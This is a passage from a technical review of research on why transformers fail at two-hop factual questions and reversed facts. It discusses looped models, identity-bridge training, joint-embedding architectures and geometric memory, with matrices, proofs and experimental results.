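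In the looped model, the layer-5 state for a bridge entity came to resemble the layer-1 state for the same entity as an input token. Their cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with about zero in the ordinary model. Shared weights therefore seem to help both by making the fact available on the second pass and by leading the model to represent Bob in a form that the block can process as if the question had named him.

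Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect without sharing weights. They fed the input vectors for each atomic fact directly into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to give the answer. Accuracy on ID–OOD questions rose to almost 100 percent, which supports their explanation. But it reached only 4 percent on OOD–OOD questions and fell to 6 percent on OOD–ID questions. Training the two halves of the network separately on the atomic facts raised these figures to 15 and 25 percent, still far below the looped model's accuracy.

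Extra depth alone does not produce the improvement. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-layer block run twice with an ordinary 8-layer transformer, which has the same effective depth. Only the looped model ever answered OOD–OOD questions correctly. It needed about 7,000 passes over the training data, while a block run four times needed about 2,000. The bridge entity was visible through the logit lens in both models on these questions, so the ordinary model again failed at the second hop.

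Kohli and colleagues also found that running the block more times after training let a model answer questions with more hops than any in its training data. Running it too many times made the model's predictions worse, a problem they call overthinking.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that an ordinary looped transformer still makes errors on facts that were absent from its two-hop training questions, although it has the bridge entity before the second pass and can recall every atomic fact in a single pass. These errors may arise because the bridge entity's state is not similar enough to its input vector; the location of the fact cannot explain them. A written chain of thought avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models of this kind, trained to write out the intermediate step, reached almost 100 percent accuracy on OOD–OOD questions.

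### The cost of each further hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training longer chains require. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on facts and questions in simple English, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" One dataset had 250 people and 10 relations, and the other had 500 people and 20 relations. There were no OOD facts, so the test covered only new combinations of familiar facts. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80 percent accuracy on new questions, with its share of all possible questions:

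| Hops | Questions, 10 relations | Share (%) | Questions, 20 relations | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40 | 200,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16 | 2,000,000 | 12.5 |

The number of training questions the models need to generalize grows roughly exponentially with the number of hops. The number of possible questions grows even faster, so the models need a smaller share of them with each added hop. For two hops, the researchers tried only one training set size for each dataset, so fewer questions might have been enough.

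Another experiment confirmed that the number of combinations matters more than the length of the chain. When every four-hop question used the same first two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough, instead of 2 million.

The order of training also made a large difference. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop questions, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, along with 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same shorter questions into the training data from the start helped much less. Patching suggests that the gradual order helped because the model could build each lookup on those it had already learned. In a model trained only on four-hop questions, the layers for the first three lookups emerged at about the same time.

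Longer chains also need more layers. With 10 relations, a model needed three layers to exceed 90 percent accuracy on two-hop questions, four for three-hop questions and five for four-hop questions. In the 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, replacing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, and replacing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Replacing later entities mattered in higher layers. This model therefore resolved the hops strictly in order, unlike Llama 3 8B, where the final answer to a four-hop question often seemed to appear first.

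Yao, Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. For some sets of relations, a transformer that answers every $k$-hop question needs at least

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits per number, $d$ is the width of the hidden state and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the entity in the question. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it has no practical force for short chains. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of their model, it requires one layer for every 1.2 million hops. The evidence that each hop costs about one layer comes from the experiments.

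### Whether the results apply to pretrained models

Some of the findings hold beyond the smallest models. Yao, Du and colleagues finetuned a pretrained GPT-2 on the larger dataset and found that it needed the same amounts of training data for three and four hops. Models with up to 770 million parameters, trained from scratch, showed similar growth. Ye and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which went through the same three stages, although its accuracy on OOD–ID questions fluctuated widely. The model's states for each bridge entity became consistent well before it could answer ID–ID questions reliably, so consistency seems necessary but not sufficient.

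Ordinary text may not give a model enough practice at combining facts. Zhang and colleagues interpret the earlier results as showing that composition emerges only above about 5.4 two-hop questions per ID fact. They cite a study that found a ratio of about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set based on Wikipedia. To reach a ratio of 7.2 with real facts, they built their dataset around 100 unusually well-connected people in Wikidata. Ye and colleagues argue that pretraining text probably combines facts more often than it states them alone, but they give no count.

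Allen-Zhu's models could barely combine two facts in their prompt, which suggests that ordinary text provides little of this practice, at least at moderate scale. Changing the wording, the answer format or the type of fact did not help, and neither did several designs that combined attention with recurrent layers. However, because the prompt supplied the facts, missing copies of facts in the upper layers cannot explain this failure.

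The division between first and second hops fits the puzzling result from Balesni and colleagues that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented first fact with a natural second one, but not two invented facts. An invented fact resembles an OOD fact, since the model learns it only on its own. Well-known facts, such as who created Scala, may have served as second hops in pretraining text. If so, the results from small models would lead us to expect success when the second fact is natural and failure when it is invented. Those results could also help explain why pretrained models do better with countries than with years as bridge entities, if text uses facts about countries as second hops more often.

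Other results fit less well. When Balesni and colleagues forced the second facts into Llama's upper layers, the model still could not use them, perhaps because those layers learned to look up a named person. In the successful repair, the upper layers trained on the states that represent the bridge entity in two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct can also use a second fact after one description of the bridge entity but not after another. The small models rarely fail this way once they have grokked, because they represent the entity nearly the same way whichever fact leads to it.

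Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for larger models. A direct test would be to teach a pretrained model an invented fact about a well-known entity, then ask for it through a natural first hop. For example, the model could be taught an invented favorite color for John Lennon, then asked for the favorite color of the performer of "Imagine". If pretrained models work like the small ones, they should fail until they have been trained to use that fact as a second hop. If they succeed without that training, pretraining must have taught them a more general way to use new facts than the ordinary small transformers learned.

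## Whether both failures come from one entity having two representations

When John Lennon's name is in a language model's prompt, the lower layers combine the name's tokens into a state that represents him. When his name is the answer, the upper layers build a state at the preceding token, from which the output matrix produces "John". Next-token training shapes the first state to help predict later tokens and the second to predict the name, but it doesn't directly require the two states to match.

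If a model's representation of an entity as an input doesn't match its representation of the same entity as an output, that mismatch could cause both failures. Training on "A is B" links A as an input to B as an output. The reverse query gives B as an input and needs A as an output, so the forward fact can help only if the model connects the two roles of each entity. In a two-hop question, the first hop produces the bridge entity as an output, but the model has stored the second fact under that entity as an input.

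### Two missing entries in one matrix

The four-token matrix that showed how training stores a single fact can also hold a chain. Each row belongs to an input token and each column to a predicted token, in the order A, B, C, D. Starting from zeros, one training step on "A B" and one on "B C", with a learning rate of 1, give

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0.75 & -0.25 & -0.25\\ -0.25 & -0.25 & 0.75 & -0.25\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

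Both trained pairs become more likely, as before. Neither step raises the entry for C after A, needed for the two-hop question, or the entry for A after B, needed for the reverse query. $p(C \mid A)$ and $p(A \mid B)$ both drop from 0.25 to about 0.17, and further training lowers them more.

Zhu and colleagues prove a matching result for their one-layer transformer. After training on "A → B" and "B → C" as separate sequences, the model predicts both almost perfectly. But when the prompt contains A and a token for the indirect relation, the probability of C never exceeds $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size. They call this property of the weights intransitivity and treat it as a counterpart to the asymmetry behind the reversal curse. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model outputs B and then receives it as input.

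However, one of the two missing entries is easier to recover than the other. Multiplying A's vector by $\Theta$ twice gives C a score of 0.625 and every other token a negative score. Doing the same with B's vector gives A and D equal scores of 0.125, so it can't identify A. Finding A requires the transpose of $\Theta$.

The double lookup finds C only because this small model uses the same coordinates for B as an output and as an input. Matching representations and a second use of the same memory are enough to answer the two-hop question here. The reverse query also requires the model to learn that the relation can run backward.

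### Reversal with one vector per entity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether transformers can learn to reverse facts when each entity has a single representation. They replaced names with learnable vectors, one per entity, and the model chose its answer from the same set of entities. They used six relations, each with an inverse. They trained the model on both directions of each fact for one group of entities and on one randomly chosen direction for another, then tested it on the missing direction.

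The researchers scored the models by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of one divided by the right answer's rank. A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 with 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the two-way group. Choosing each model's best checkpoint by its test score slightly inflated these figures, but random ranking would score close to zero.

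Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, and trained ordinary next-token models on the same kind of facts. Accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0 percent at every depth they tried. It stayed at zero when the model used the same token vectors for input and output. Sharing token vectors does not give an entity one representation if its name has two tokens, because no single token vector stands for the whole name.

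The contrast supports the hypothesis, but one vector per entity can't be enough on its own. The entities in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues were also single tokens, and those models still failed. They had only 140 two-way pairs to learn from, while Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps, so the number of examples or the length of training may explain the difference.

To make the two roles match for entities with ordinary names, Wang and Sun used a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts representations instead of tokens. A recognition module reads a name and produces a vector for the entity. A semantic module takes the source and the relation and predicts a vector for the target. Training brings this prediction closer to the recognition module's vector for the target's name than to the vectors of other entities in the batch.

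This gives the forward fact a possible way to affect the reverse query. To make B the best match after A, training can move B's vector, and the model then reads the moved vector when a question names B. The table shows the scores on reversed facts, averaged over three runs:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
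| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The model can therefore learn reversal from named entities without reversed text for the test facts. But besides changing the match between roles, the design has the model choose among whole entities instead of predicting tokens, and the researchers have to tell the model where each entity's representation is. They infer the mismatch in ordinary transformers from this design's success and do not measure it directly.

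### Interference between similar names

Scores fall as the JEPA model gets deeper. Wang and Sun attribute this to a second problem, which they call *entanglement*. The model uses the same weights to build different entities' vectors from their names, so learning about one entity can change the model's representation of another.

They derive the effect for a single MLP layer. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two entities in the same training step, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the activations inside the layer when it processes their names. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes $a$ by

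$$\Delta a = -\eta\, \lVert\alpha\rVert^2\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\, (\alpha^{\top}\beta)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the change that would help with $a$. The second is a share of the change meant for $b$, and its size depends on how much the two sets of activations overlap. If both have length one and a dot product of 0.3, $a$ also receives 30 percent of the correction for $b$. The derivation holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed during the step, although training also changes them.

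By default, ten entities shared each first or last token. When 20 did, some deeper models scored nearly zero, and widening the layers from 768 to 1,280 numbers helped only a little. Replacing the last MLP layer of the recognition module with a *memory layer* helped much more. A memory layer has very many internal units but activates only a few for each input, so different names can have almost separate entries. Extra capacity cannot explain the gain, because two ordinary layers with nearly as many parameters (61.1 million versus 61.4 million) did worse.

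Ordinary next-token models still failed to reverse facts when given memory layers. This suggests that the mismatch between input and output is the main obstacle in these experiments, and that interference matters once the model has overcome it. Interference might also contribute to the drop that Ma and colleagues saw when they used longer names with their identity bridge for reversal.

Wang and Sun also report a task that connects reversal with chaining. The training text gives facts such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", and the test asks for the value of Z. The model learns from the third fact to produce Z from a sum of 8, so completing "Z equals" requires the reverse step, from Z to 8. The JEPA model with a memory layer scored 0.718 on single deductions, while next-token models failed.

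On larger problems, where the requested value was three deductions from the known ones, the same design outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models from early 2025 that had all the facts in their prompts. One change to the model therefore let it both reverse facts and build on the results. However, it built the chain over many training steps, as each new value entered the weights, whereas a two-hop question requires both steps in a single forward pass.

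### Identity sentences for two-hop questions

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) proposed a simpler way to connect the roles for two-hop questions. They trained transformers from scratch on separate facts of the form "A's first relation is B" and "B's second relation is C". The training data contained no two-hop questions, so every test question was out-of-distribution. Their method, the identity bridge, adds one short training sequence for each bridge entity B, with B as both the input and the answer.

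They first looked for the gap with activation patching. They took the hidden state that represents B at the end of the first fact and inserted it in place of B's name in the second. If the model treated this state as equivalent to the name, it should have predicted C. Without the identity sentences, the model failed completely on the out-of-distribution facts.

With the identity sentences, 12-layer models built in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered close to 100 percent of two-hop questions correctly when each source had only one first-hop relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity sentences, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact. The model evidently did not learn from some entities that every entity has the same identity in both roles.

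The mechanism helps explain the decline with more relations. Lin, Chen and Xu analyze a model with uniform attention, which adds up the scores from all the input tokens. As in the one-layer proof for reversal, gradient descent favors weights with a small nuclear norm, so it tends to use one channel for several associations. The matrices from the married couple example apply here too, with A and B as inputs and B and C as outputs. The two facts and the identity sentence require three of the four entries. Filling in the fourth, for C after A, lowers the norm from about 2.24 to 2, as it did for the reverse fact. Without the identity sentence, the entry for B after B is also free. The norm is then the same whether both free entries are zero or both are filled in, so minimizing it doesn't favor a link from A to C.

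In the proof, the identity sentences also make the second relation favor answers more strongly, because it has to overcome B's own score, which now favors B, to produce C. This helps C get the highest score when the question contains A and both relations. Lin, Chen and Xu prove that every two-hop answer is then correct if there are enough entities. Without the identity sentences, the two relations' effects on the scores cancel, and the bridge entity outscores the answer.

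### A shortcut learned from separate facts

In this solution, the model links A directly to C without a second lookup, and the relations select the type of answer. Lin, Chen and Xu call this a shortcut. It differs from the shortcuts in pretrained models because A and C never appear together in the training text. It becomes harder to use when A leads to several bridge entities and therefore to several possible answers.

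Stronger regularization, through either higher weight decay or smaller random initial weights, improved accuracy in these harder cases. The state for "A's first relation" then moved closer to the state for B itself before the model began to answer two-hop questions correctly. So the full hypothesis, in which B as an output comes to match B as an input, may describe these models better than it describes models that rely on a direct link. But the evidence comes from two-dimensional projections of the hidden states, and such projections can distort distances.

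In *Feature Resemblance* (2026), Xu, Yan and Zhang explain the identity bridge as a form of analogy. If two entities share one property, the model may learn similar features for both and transfer other properties between them. Here A and B share a property because A's first relation and B's identity sentence both have B as the answer. Once their features are similar, training that links B to C also links A to C.

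For a simplified transformer block, they prove that the identity sentences are both necessary and sufficient. If the training data includes them, the model answers every test question correctly at some point in training, and the cosine similarity between the features of A and B approaches 1. Otherwise, the similarity stays near zero and the model does no better than guessing, even though it fits all the facts. The proof assumes that the attention and output layers are trained one after the other, that the vectors are very high-dimensional, and that the first-hop and identity sentences are repeated more often than the second-hop facts.

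A GPT-2 model with ordinary training behaved the same way. It answered 99.7 percent of the test questions correctly with identity sentences and none without them. The feature similarity was 0.96 with the sentences and 0.02 without them.

However, these test questions leave out the first relation. If Ann's boss is Bob and Bob's doctor is Cal, the prompt contains only "Ann" and "doctor", and the model is marked correct for answering "Cal". Read literally, that answer means Ann's own doctor is Cal. This works as two-hop reasoning only because each source has a single first-hop relation. If Ann also had a tutor, making her features resemble Bob's could not indicate whether the question was about her boss's doctor or her tutor's.

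The theorems also imply that training order matters. In two-hop terms, identity sentences should not help if they are added after the model has learned both facts. This follows partly from the proof's setup, which freezes the attention layer before the late sentences arrive. But Xu and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2 with ordinary training on the analogy task, where accuracy was 0.7 percent when half of the similarity facts came last and 100 percent when they came first. If the result carries over to large models, late finetuning on identity sentences would be a poor way to fix two-hop failures on facts a model already knows.

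Lin, Chen and Xu suggest that pretraining already provides an implicit identity bridge, because the open model OLMo 2 can reliably repeat the name of a bridge entity. This is weak evidence, since repeating a name only requires attention to copy it from the prompt. A model could do that without connecting the facts it has stored under the name to the states from which it predicts the name. If the ability to repeat names were enough, pretrained models should rarely fail at two-hop questions when they know both facts.

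They also finetuned pretrained models on single facts, then used prompts that skipped the first relation, such as one asking what city a novel was born in. On questions the models had learned to answer, these prompts made the birthplace of the novel's author much more likely. This fits a direct link from the novel to the city, but the models could also have processed the prompt as a question about the author and recalled the author first.

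### What matching representations leave unsolved

Matching representations would remove only one obstacle to a two-hop answer, because the second fact must also be stored in high enough layers. A reverse query needs only one lookup, which can take place in any layer that stores the right association.

The ordinary transformer that Zhang and colleagues studied had overcome the first obstacle but not the second. Looped models removed both at once, so we can't tell from their success how much each obstacle contributes.

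The contrast between GPT-3 and Allen-Zhu's models on facts in the prompt is also hard to explain with a single cause. A mismatch in how a model stores entities in its weights does not explain why combining facts stated in the prompt was so much harder than reversing one, although the tests differ in ways that prevent a clean comparison.

### Global structure from separate pairs

So far, the argument has assumed that a model stores facts as separate associations and needs something extra to connect them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, challenge that assumption. They distinguish two ways to compute the score of entity $v$ after entity $u$:

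$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top} \Phi(v)$$

In associative memory, the vectors $\Phi$ are arbitrary labels and $W$ lists the trained pairs. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves represent the connections, so entities that are close in the network of facts have similar vectors even if they never appeared together.

The main test used a graph in which many branches of equal length start from one root. The model learned which nodes were neighbors, and for 75 percent of the branches it also learned the first node on the path from the root to the branch's end. It then had to name the first node for the remaining branches. With associative memory, this requires following the branch back one link at a time, which takes as many as ten lookups in some graphs. Trained transformers still reached up to 100 percent accuracy on graphs with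 as many as 50,000 nodes.

This is possible because the vectors for the two ends of a branch were more similar to each other than to the vectors for nodes on other branches, so the model could choose the root's neighbor that best matched the end node. This structure appeared even when the model had trained only on pairs of neighboring nodes. Models whose input vectors were frozen at random values failed at the path task, which suggests that models need this structure to solve it.

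A chain of three entities shows where the extra information comes from. The matrix on the left has a 1 for each trained pair, in both directions, and splits into two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 1&0&1\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35&0.5&0.35\\ 0.5&0.71&0.5\\ 0.35&0.5&0.35 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.35&0.5&-0.35\\ 0.5&-0.71&0.5\\ -0.35&0.5&-0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

The training pairs don't link A and C, but the first part gives A and C a score of 0.35. A model that mostly keeps this part has combined two separate facts. The second part cancels the extra score and restores the plain list of pairs.

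This suggests another explanation for the identity bridge. The first part also gives B a high score after itself, 0.71, which is an error if B never follows B in training. A model can correct the error by learning the second part, but it then loses the link between A and C. Identity sentences make "B after B" correct, so there is less reason to learn the second part. Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose this explanation for the two-hop results, and found that adding identity pairs to their graphs usually removed the corresponding pattern from the vectors.

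It is unclear why models learn the geometry. On small graphs, a wide model could fit the pairs associatively in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The same architectures could store all the pairs associatively, and for these graphs the associative solution was about as compact as the geometry. The geometry also appeared without weight decay. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute it to gradient descent's tendency to favor the strongest patterns in the whole graph, but they show this only in part, and for a simpler two-layer model.

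These results weaken the claim that next-token training leaves facts unconnected unless someone adds a way to connect them. They do less to weaken the idea that an entity has separate representations as an input and as an output. A dot product is the same in both directions, so purely geometric memory should make every fact reversible. Yet Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include both directions of each link in the training data for their large graphs to avoid the reversal curse. Each node then has the same neighbors as an input and as an output, which may bring its two representations together.

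The graphs also have only one kind of link, so a model can choose the right branch just by knowing which nodes are close. Lennon is close to his mother, his wife and his birthplace, so a model answering a question about him must also use the relation in the question. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that the evidence for this kind of reasoning is so far limited to symbolic tasks.

### How the predictions differ

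If the mismatch between roles is the main cause of both failures, reducing it should improve reverse queries and two-hop questions together. If it is only one requirement among several, some changes should help one and not the other:

| Change to the model | Prediction with one main cause | Prediction with separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| One representation for both roles | Both improve | Two-hop questions still fail if the second fact is stored too low |
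| Same layers run twice | Both improve if looping makes the roles match | Only two-hop questions improve |
| More ordinary layers | Little change in either | Longer chains become possible, but reversal does not improve |

The results on depth fit separate causes better than a shared one. Yao, Du and colleagues found that models needed more layers for longer chains, while Wang and Sun found that reversal in the JEPA models got worse with more layers. But entanglement could explain that decline, so these results do not rule out that a mismatch between an entity's two representations contributes to both failures.

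Testing reverse queries in a looped transformer would be more informative. The model would need to train on many relations in both directions, as in Wang and Sun's experiments, but on some facts only in the forward direction. The same facts could also be used in two-hop questions. If looping improved the two-hop answers and made each entity's two representations match, but reverse accuracy stayed at zero, a mismatch between the representations could not be the main cause of the reversal curse in that model.

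The geometric memory hypothesis predicts instead that a model that learns only "A is B" and "B is C", with no reversed facts or identity sentences, will still develop similar vectors for A and C, and that this similarity will help with both the two-hop question and the reverse queries. The graph experiments do not settle this for large sets of facts because their training data included the reverse links.
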